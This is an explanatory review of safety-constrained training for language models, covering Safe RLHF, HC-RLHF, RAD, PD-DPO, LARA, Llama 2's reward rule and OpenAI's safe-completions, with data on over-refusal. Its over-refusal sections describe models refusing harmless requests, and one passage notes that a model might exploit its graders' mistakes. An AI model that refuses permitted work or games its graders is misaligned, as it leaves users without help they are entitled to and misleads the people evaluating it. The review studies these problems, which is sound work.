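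The new cost model is probably the more useful contribution. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons between answers as well as from safe and unsafe labels, and five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. The comparisons can push a harmless answer's cost above zero, which classes it as unsafe, because the other answers are even more harmless. The new model learns only from labels, on 2,500 prompt-answer pairs. Annotators marked an answer unsafe if it contained anything that could assist misuse, whatever the user's apparent intention.

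Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the new cost model classed 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. The old cost model classed 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. Both models were right about 91% of the time when they classed an answer as safe, but the old one missed most of the safe answers. The old model had been far more accurate on its own test data, so the choice of prompts may explain part of this failure. On XSTest, an independent set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, the new model scored 0.91 and the old one 0.07 on the same answers.

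The paper also tested jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. The new cost model classified 106 of 120 answers to such prompts as safe after the new training and 22 after Safe RLHF, but it had also guided one of the two training runs. Human judges saw a much smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half a win, they preferred the new model's answers 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness.

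### Testing a model before accepting it

A developer can also check whether the finished model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* proposes a method called HC-RLHF, which holds back some prompts for this purpose. During training it imposes a deliberately pessimistic limit:

> mean cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

K rises with the confidence required and falls as the number of prompts grows. The method increases K further because training repeatedly adjusts the model on the same prompts, which makes it look safer on them than it is elsewhere. The trained model then answers m held-out prompts, and the developer computes an upper bound on its true mean cost:

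> U = mean cost + t · s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which is commonly used to estimate how far a sample mean may be from the true mean. For 90% confidence and many prompts, t is about 1.28. If U is at most τ, the developer accepts the model. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the earlier model. This design follows the "Seldonian" framework of *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), in which users of an algorithm specify unwanted behaviour and how often they will tolerate it.

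Suppose the limit is zero, the mean cost is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the upper bound on the mean cost is −0.10, so the model passes. With 400 prompts, the bound is 0.34 and the model fails, because the sample is too small to rule out a true mean above zero.

At 90% confidence, the procedure accepts a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit in at most 10% of runs. It doesn't limit how many answers are harmful. If the held-out set consists of the hundred answers from the opening example, the standard deviation is about 5.1, the bound is 0.17, and the model fails. With 4,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound falls to −0.39 and the model passes, even though it has given forty extremely harmful answers. It passes because the larger sample gives a better estimate of the mean, which is below the limit.

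To limit how often a model gives harmful answers, the developer has to count them. Suppose a model gives 300 independent answers and none exceeds the permitted level of harm. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a failure.

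The calculation also requires fresh prompts. If a developer tries ten models that each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes the 300-answer test is about 40%, so reporting only that model's result would be misleading.

In the paper's experiment, HC-RLHF trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model thirty times, with a permitted error rate of 10%, and never returned a model that broke the limit. If the runs were independent, thirty successes would put the error rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, narrowly within the permitted 10%. However, the runs resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

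Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. However, there was only one run at each limit. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29.

The guarantee assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but the paper acknowledges that they may rephrase requests to evade detection. It also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation with thousands of prompts, but rare extreme costs make it less accurate. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a disastrous answer, there is about a two-thirds chance that a test set of 4,000 will include no such prompt, and the bound will then not reflect the risk.

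HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons. It doesn't use the safe and unsafe labels that made zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers in Safe RLHF's cost model, so a certified mean cost below zero doesn't by itself show that the typical answer is safe.

### Limits on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance). This method compares the trained model with a reference model across the whole range of costs, from the safest answers to the most harmful, instead of comparing only their averages.

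Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of answers do not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median cost and the worst 1% of answers begin at Q(0.99). Ideally, the new model would achieve first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that its Q is no higher than the reference model's at any q. Its typical answers and its worst answers would then both be at most as harmful as the reference model's.

Full dominance is a demanding target, since a new model is often better at some ranks and worse at others. RAD therefore imposes a looser requirement:

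> ∫₀¹ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The formula adds up the improvements over all ranks, with weights w that average 1, and requires a total of at least κ. Because it counts every deterioration as zero, a model can meet the requirement without dominating the reference. Suppose the reference model gives ninety-nine answers of cost 10 and one of cost 20, and the new model gives the hundred answers from the opening example. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, which satisfies the κ = 10 used in the experiments, even though the cost of the worst answer has risen from 20 to 50.

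Chittepu and colleagues prove that the full reduction in risk follows only if no rank has deteriorated. They say that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

Giving more weight to the worst answers offers more protection. If all the weight is on the worst 1% of answers, the new model in this example shows no improvement and fails. Weighting only the worst share corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that takes the mean cost within that share. Other schemes put all the weight on one rank, which corresponds to value at risk (VaR), or increase the weight smoothly towards the worst answers. A medical service could choose a more cautious weighting than a general assistant.

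The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and three training runs per method. The cost model estimated the share of safe answers. As a separate check, GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were less harmful on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used to train any of the models.

| Method | Share of safe answers | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
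| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one rank (VaR) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst share (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Replacing the mean with a distribution helped only when the method gave more weight to the worst answers. The equal-weight version did no better than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the upper tail, which is the trade a cautious developer would want. It also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. Its lead on HarmBench is smaller than the variation between runs, so there is only weak evidence that the improvement extends to new kinds of attack.

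RAD's limit is relative to the reference model, which avoids the problem of an arbitrary zero. But if the reference model is very harmful, a model that greatly improves on it can still be harmful.

### Training on preference pairs directly

All these methods use reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of memory because several large networks must run together. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids it by training the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO relies on a formula for the best model when a penalty of strength β discourages drift from a reference model:

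> π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so the model's own probabilities can replace a reward model.

A safety limit complicates this, because training must now favour answers with a high R − λC. Annotators compare answers on helpfulness and on harm, but nobody has compared them on that combination. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* solves the problem with a method called PD-DPO. It first trains a model π_help by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness pairs. It then trains the final model π on the harm pairs, minimising a loss that simplifies to

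> −log σ( (β/λ) · [log(π_help(h)/π(h)) − log(π_help(s)/π(s))] )

where h is the more harmful answer and s the safer one. At the optimum, the odds of h against s are those under π_help multiplied by exp(−λ · (C(h) − C(s))/β). For a cost difference of 2 and β = 1, a λ of 1 makes the harmful answer about 7 times less likely relative to the safer one, and a λ of 2 makes it about 55 times less likely. The experiments used β = 0.1, which makes the effect far stronger.

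PD-DPO trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three, and its basic version fits on a single 96-gigabyte processor. According to the paper, C-DPO still trains reward and cost models, then uses them to relabel the preference pairs. SACPO trains two models but needs the best λ in advance. SafeDPO trains only one, and swaps the labels in a pair when the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe.

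The basic version of PD-DPO uses a fixed λ. A second version adjusts λ to meet a cost limit. This takes less than an hour of extra training, but it again requires a cost model, and the paper uses one from Safe RLHF. The paper reports tests of this version at four limits.

| Permitted mean cost | Measured mean cost | Measured mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
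| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

As expected, a looser limit made answers both more helpful and more harmful. But in three of the four cases, the measured cost was above the limit. This doesn't prove that training failed, because training and evaluation used different versions of the cost model, and their scales may differ. A threshold therefore means little without the scorer it was set for. Raising the limit by only 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, changed the reward more than the previous increase of 0.095, which suggests that chance or unstable training contributed to the results.

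When scored by the released Beaver models, PD-DPO beat all its competitors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. However, Beaver-v3 outperformed PD-DPO on the Safe RLHF test prompts.

The paper proves that the loss of reward and the violation of the limit shrink towards zero given enough training rounds, human safety labels and varied preference data. The proof assumes that the model stores a separate probability for every possible answer to every prompt, which neural networks do not do, and the practical versions of the method omit some of the proof's restrictions. The guarantee also applies to a model drawn at random from all the training rounds, whereas developers normally deploy the model from the last round.

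### One multiplier for each limit

The difference between the last model and a random one matters more when there are several limits, because each needs its own multiplier and all of them change during training. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, set out the general form. For limits on comprehensibility, cultural sensitivity and toxicity, training would maximise the mean of

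> quality + λ₁ · (comprehensibility − τC) + λ₂ · (sensitivity − τK) + λ₃ · (τT − toxicity)

minus the usual penalty for drift. Each multiplier adjusts itself as λ does in Safe RLHF. If the texts are clear enough but too toxic, λ₁ falls and λ₃ rises, so extra clarity can't compensate for toxicity. However, each limit still applies only to an average.

The model and its multipliers can keep overcorrecting for each other. A high multiplier on harm makes the model more cautious. Once the model is too cautious, the multiplier starts to fall, but it stays too high for a while, so the model becomes even more cautious. Later the same thing happens in the other direction.

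A simplified calculation shows how this can get worse. Let x be the amount by which the model's caution exceeds its correct level, and y the amount by which the penalty weight exceeds its correct value. At each step, x increases by 0.1 · y and y decreases by 0.1 · x. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the pair circles the correct point (0, 0) and moves about 0.5% farther from it per step. After 100 steps it is 64% farther away than at the start. The average over a full circle is close to the correct point, which explains why standard proofs can give guarantees for the average model but not for the last one.

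Li and colleagues use an "optimistic" update, which predicts the next change from the last two. If g is the current violation of a limit, the multiplier responds to

> 2 · g(now) − g(previous)

Suppose the violation has fallen from 3 to 1. An ordinary update still raises the penalty weight because the model is over the limit. The optimistic update uses 2 · 1 − 3 = −1 in place of 1 and lowers the weight, since at this rate the model will soon be too cautious.

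They illustrate this with a model that can give only two answers, one of which is more rewarding but permitted at most 30% of the time. With the same large step sizes, the ordinary method kept oscillating and the optimistic one settled at 30%. They then trained Alpaca-7B with the released Beaver scorers, and the optimistic method achieved higher reward and better safety. This experiment had only one limit, and they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise the ordinary method (0.5 for λ, compared with 0.04 for Beaver-v3). The result shows that the optimistic method works with large step sizes, but not that it helps at normal ones or works with three limits.

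The proof applies to the final model produced by training and allows any number of limits. If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the model would converge to the best solution. A neural network is only guaranteed to come close, and how close depends on the errors in each update. The proof also requires that a single model can meet every limit with room to spare. If the thresholds for clarity, sensitivity and toxicity conflict, no such model exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

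### Setting the penalty without retraining

Changing a limit in any of these methods normally requires retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which avoids this by leaving the language model unchanged and scoring its answers by R − λC during generation.

To set λ, the developer collects several answers to each prompt in a small set and scores them for reward (R) and cost (C). For any trial λ, weighting each answer by exp((R − λC)/β) gives the mean cost to expect from a model that favoured answers in proportion to these weights. This mean never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which it equals the limit.

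In the wasp example, suppose the unchanged model writes the thorough and cautious answers equally often, β = 1, and the permitted mean cost is −0.5. The thorough answer may appear in at most a quarter of cases. Its share is 26.9% at λ = 1, which is slightly too high, and about 25% at λ = 1.05. If the limit changes, only the search for λ has to be repeated, using the same scored answers.

The most direct use of LARA is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N complete answers and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. On test prompts, the calculated λ met the cost limit, while smaller values broke it and larger values reduced helpfulness more than was needed to meet it. LARA can also guide the choice of each token, but the paper calls λ a heuristic in that case because the calculation applies to complete answers.

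For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. When the released Beaver models scored answers to 1,024 prompts, best-of-N with this λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF was better than all of them. Best-of-N saves computation in training but needs more for each prompt, because it has to generate N answers.

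GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave almost the same ratings to best-of-N with no safety penalty, with the calculated λ and with a much larger λ. The paper attributes this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver scorers. A judge that largely fails to separate the two qualities would be less likely to detect a trade-off between them. That explanation is plausible, but the change in safety could also appear mainly in the cost models' scores. LARA limits the mean of a cost model's scores, so meeting that limit does not show which explanation is right.

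## OpenAI's safe-completions: a safety score that multiplies helpfulness

Google, Meta and OpenAI have each combined safety and helpfulness by a simpler rule than those above, with no multiplier to adjust. Google's rule was for LaMDA, a family of chatbot models with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe how the model writes several candidate replies and discards any whose predicted safety is below a threshold. It then ranks the rest by

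> 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's own estimate of the probability that human raters would give the reply that label.

If a user writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" makes sense but would fit almost any conversation. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, it scores 2.95. A reply that mentions the songs might get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, for a score of 3.95. A witty insult about one country's singers might reach 4.4, but the model will already have discarded it if it falls below the safety threshold.

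This method sets a safety limit for each answer and measures quality with a weighted sum, much like the town council's choice among its drafts. Google trained the safety scorer on crowdworkers' labels of whether a reply broke any of a list of safety objectives. Fine-tuning and filtering made LaMDA's replies much safer, but they still fell far short of the crowdworkers' own. A filter can only remove the unsafe replies that its scorer detects.

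Meta applied a threshold during training instead. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and a rule for choosing between their scores:

> reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
>
> reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

On an ordinary question, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. (Training then rescales the reward and subtracts the usual penalty for drift.) On a prompt tagged as risky, helpfulness doesn't count, so a one-line refusal receives the same reward as a careful explanation with the same safety score.

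On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold missed 45% of the unsafe answers. If the same held for ordinary prompts, training would have rewarded nearly half of the unsafe answers to those prompts for helpfulness alone.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. It replaced refusal training, in which a model learns either to answer a prompt fully or to decline it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of refusal training with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, answered the neutrally worded request in full but declined the slightly more suspicious-sounding one in a single sentence.

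Requests like these are dual-use because the same information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. They are common in biology and computer security. When GPT-5 received the neutrally worded request, it withheld the specifics, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draw up a checklist for suppliers.

Safe-completion training teaches the model three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions in full. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. OpenAI calls this second kind of response a safe-completion, and also uses the name for the whole method. If the model can't safely help even in part, it declines, gives a brief reason and suggests an alternative. In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of the shop with earbuds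 in their bag. The model answer is a refusal, with an explanation that this is against the law and a suggestion to save up for the earbuds.

The choice among these responses depends on a written specification of which outputs are safe. Each prompt belongs to a safety category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy, and each category has its own specification. In the first stage of training, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant specification, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the assistant to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so that it learns to apply the specification without being shown it. An earlier OpenAI method, deliberative alignment, worked the same way but gave the model only two options, to comply or to refuse.

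OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old version, the model refused any prompt that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled such a request. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or the disclosure of sensitive data. The model can therefore answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods.

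The request matters only when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm. The model should then refuse even general information that the policy otherwise allows. The limit is a set of written rules from OpenAI's policy staff, which a scorer has to turn into a number.

### What multiplying the scores does

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which two reward models score each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Borderline and minor violations score in between.

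The helpfulness score h covers two kinds of help. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for instance by suggesting useful alternatives or explaining a refusal clearly. An answer can get a high h by doing well on either. The reward is the product of the two scores:

> r = h × s

The request about removing a wasps' nest shows the effect. The scores are again invented.

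| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, including the petrol method | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Safe methods only | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Refusal that explains how to find a professional | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Training would favour the answer that gives only safe methods. The thorough answer gets less reward than a considerate refusal, and the bare refusal gets almost none even though it is perfectly safe.

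Extra helpfulness can make up for a minor safety violation under this reward. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 earns 0.5, the same as one with h = 0.5 and s = 1. A strict limit would not allow this, so the safety part of the reward isn't a constraint in the mathematical sense, although OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, calls it a "safety constraint".

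The product acts like a limit only at s = 0, where the reward is zero however helpful the answer is. But the reward is also zero when h = 0, so it doesn't distinguish between a useless answer and a dangerous one. A strict limit would rule out only the dangerous one. This probably matters little in practice, since the model can nearly always write a refusal with a helpful suggestion, which gets a higher reward than either answer.

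More generally, a violation gets a higher reward than complying if its safety score is higher than the helpfulness of the best compliant answer divided by the helpfulness of the violating one. Suppose the fullest answer has h = 1 and the best compliant answer has h = 0.7. Any violation mild enough to score above 0.7 for safety then gets the higher reward. If the helpfulness scorer gives more credit for good alternatives and the compliant answer rises to 0.9, a violation must score above 0.9 for safety to do so. Credit for indirect help therefore reduces the incentive to break the policy and also makes refusals more pleasant to read.

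The more steeply s falls once an answer violates the policy, the more closely the product resembles a limit. If even a slight violation scored 0.3, the model would rarely gain by committing one. Yuan and colleagues describe the intermediate scores only as "borderline, low-severity violations", which doesn't specify how steeply s falls.

Multiplication does avoid one fault of weighted sums. Suppose the model can write three answers:

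| Answer | h | s | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very helpful, clearly unsafe | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Middling on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nearly useless, fully safe | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A weighted sum never ranks the middling answer first, whatever the weights. If the two weights add up to 1, the middling answer always scores 0.5, while one of the other answers always scores at least 0.55. The product does rank it first, because the effect of losing safety depends on how helpful the answer is. Lowering s by 0.1 reduces the product by 0.09 when h is 0.9, but by only 0.02 when h is 0.2. In a weighted sum, it reduces the score by the same amount whatever h is.

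The scale of the safety score also helps, because every fully compliant answer has s = 1 and the model gets no extra reward for being more cautious than the policy requires. Multiplying the raw scores of the council's four drafts, as Q · C · K · (1 − T), gives 0.41, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.50, so the bland fourth draft wins again. If each factor except Q is instead set to 1 whenever a draft meets the requirement, drafts 3 and 4 keep their full quality scores of 0.78 and 0.60. Draft 3 then wins if the penalties cut draft 1's reward by more than about 15% and draft 2's by more than about 8%.

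Each answer gets its own reward, so a very cautious answer to one user can't offset a harmful answer to another, as it can when Safe RLHF limits only the average harm. But the developer doesn't set a permitted level of harm. How often the trained model breaks the policy depends on the scorers and the training, and OpenAI can only measure this by testing the model.

### Two comparisons on ChatGPT prompts

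Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The first was a controlled experiment in which they trained two models, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and all other data the same. The second compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could affect the results.

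The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. Two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour and about 14% concerned hate. The rest involved sensitive information or erotic content. A reasoning model classified the user's apparent intent as benign, dual-use or malicious, and automatic graders judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. Safe answers also received a helpfulness mark:

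| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No value, for example a bare refusal |
| 2 | No direct help, but safety education or advice on wellbeing |
| 3 | Partial help, or concrete alternatives |
| 4 | A full and detailed answer |

In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was safer than the other model on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. Its share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

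The dual-use result from the controlled experiment is good evidence for the method, because refusal training handles dual-use prompts badly and the two models differed only in their safety training. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Some loss is to be expected, because useful information added to a refusal could break the policy, whereas a bare refusal contains nothing that could.

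The gain of more than one point on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds. A bare refusal scores 1 by definition and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a full point without doing any of what the user asked. Safe-completion training explicitly rewards refusals with advice and alternatives, so a gain on this scale was almost guaranteed.

Marking helpfulness only on safe answers can also distort a comparison. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 prompts fully and safely and gives bare refusals to the other 40, for a mean helpfulness mark of 2.8. Another model answers the same 60, refuses 20 and gives unsafe answers to 20. The unsafe answers don't count, so its mean mark is 3.25, and the less safe model looks more helpful. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the safe-completion models were mostly at least as safe as the models they were compared with, so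 this distortion is unlikely to explain their lead in helpfulness.

The graders are a bigger concern. OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models to follow it and built the graders that checked whether they did. As with the released Beaver scorers, this test might miss a model that had learned to exploit the graders' mistakes. If the graders applied the new policy on illicit behaviour, they may also have judged o3 by rules it had never learned.

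### What human reviewers thought

OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers to check the automatic results. The reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three to five reviewers judged each pair, and they had to apply their own idea of safety because they didn't see OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
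|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Excluding ties, the reviewers preferred the safe-completion model in about 64% of cases in both pairs. This suggests that better safety training, rather than greater general ability, could explain most of GPT-5 Thinking's helpfulness lead on such prompts.

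The improvement in safety was smaller. In the controlled experiment, the share of answers that reviewers considered unsafe or borderline unsafe fell from 13% to 10%. But the share rated clearly unsafe, the lowest rating, fell by a third, and it was half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. When asked which answer best balanced helping the user with avoiding harm, reviewers chose the safe-completion models' answers much more often.

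These ratings are the most convincing evidence in the paper because they don't depend on OpenAI's policy or graders. However, they cover only illicit behaviour, not hate and harassment, which are the subjects closest to toxicity.

### Milder failures

Yuan and colleagues also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. A reasoning model, this time without access to the policy, rated the harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its severity and likelihood. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less harmful overall.

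The clearest figures come from a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% were rated moderate or high for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, so additional mild mistakes can't explain its lower share. The controlled experiment's two models were about equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

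The formula should make failures milder. A severe violation gets no reward, while a minor one keeps part of its reward, so a model that breaks the policy gets more reward when the violation is minor.

The experiments don't test the multiplication itself, though. In the controlled experiment, the two models differed in both their rewards and the kinds of response they had learned. Yuan and colleagues also didn't train a model on a weighted sum of the same two scores, or with an adjustable penalty, and either might have worked just as well with the same policy and scorers.

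Results for the rest of the GPT-5 family were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the company's own safety tests and says all GPT-5 models use safe-completions. The faster model, gpt-5-main, produced fewer unsafe answers than its predecessor GPT-4o on prompts about illicit behaviour, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completions. But gpt-5-main did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual content by hand and found that the violations were low severity.

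Safe-completions may help less against toxicity. A question about chemistry often has a useful general answer, but a request for a threatening message has no harmless part that the model could write. The controlled experiment found an improvement on malicious prompts about hate, so the method may still help there, perhaps by producing better refusals.

### Measuring over-refusal in deployed assistants

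A test that only checks for unsafe answers can't detect over-refusal, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect score. Developers therefore need a second test with harmless prompts, especially ones that sound harmful.

*Llama 2* contains an early example. Meta defined a false refusal as declining a legitimate request because of irrelevant safety concerns, which excluded refusals because the model lacked an ability, such as joining a video call. A classifier then detected refusals in the answers to two sets of prompts. The false refusal rate was about 0.05% on ordinary requests and much higher on 210 prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

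Training on more safety data made false refusals more frequent on both sets, but the mean helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta would have missed the problem if it had looked only at that score.

Safe-completions make over-refusal harder to count. A classifier that looks for refusals may not flag a vague answer to a harmless question, or a good answer surrounded by warnings. The four-point helpfulness scale is better suited to these cases, because an answer that scores 3 instead of 4 counts as a loss.

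Improving how a model refuses also doesn't make it refuse less often. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a way to steer models towards explanations and constructive alternatives, but by design it doesn't change which requests they refuse. If a model refuses some harmless requests, the people who make them will get a more informative refusal but still no answer.

OpenAI still used the term safe-completions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), where the safety section opens under the heading "Safe Completions". The section's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are not disallowed under OpenAI's policies. For agents, the rate covers tool use as well as text. The aim of the 2025 method has clearly survived, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI still multiplies helpfulness by safety, because a developer can calculate a safe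 completion rate for a model trained with any reward.

A bare refusal counts as safe by this measure, so OpenAI also plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. It reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. According to OpenAI, Astra is also less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgemental caveats. This definition of over-refusal is broader than Meta's and probably closer to what annoys users.

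OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks from difficult cases that its existing models had not yet handled well, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. This selection can also make a new model look safer than it is, because the new model may have weaknesses that the older models didn't have.

Astra's limits also depend on who is asking. OpenAI applies stricter thresholds in areas such as sexual content and eating disorders to users it believes are under 18. In its safety overview, OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Astra could therefore refuse more legitimate requests from a security researcher whose work looks suspicious.

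Refusal remains important for the most dangerous subjects. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic tests harmful and benign requests separately. Its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 reported harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. The card also gave a refusal rate for benign requests.

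Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe over-refusal as generally rare. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates" on subjects related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, says that the model responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These tests used single requests rather than long conversations.

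The trade-off was still visible in computer security. In security tests with its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions, so a model that becomes stricter with attackers is likely to turn away some defenders too.

Safeguards outside the model can also block users' requests. Anthropic says the safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, will continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution, because the model has stronger cyber capabilities. They block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety benchmarks without such system-level safeguards to measure the model alone. A refusal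 rate measured this way can understate how often users are wrongly turned away, because a classifier may block harmless requests that the model would have answered.

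## Toxicity limits enforced while the text is being generated

A classifier can also steer the wording while the model is generating text. Its mistakes then affect every text it guides, so it matters what its score measures.

### What a toxicity score measures

Developers usually train a toxicity classifier on online comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Its score is the estimated probability of the toxic label, but people often misread it as a measure of severity, as if 0.8 were twice as bad as 0.4. "You're an idiot" could score close to 1 because almost everyone would call it toxic, while a politely worded threat might score 0.4 because the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

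The best-known scorer is Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, review 241 papers that use or study it. They conclude that its scores don't correspond to severity, to the share of annotators who would object, or to how common toxic text is.

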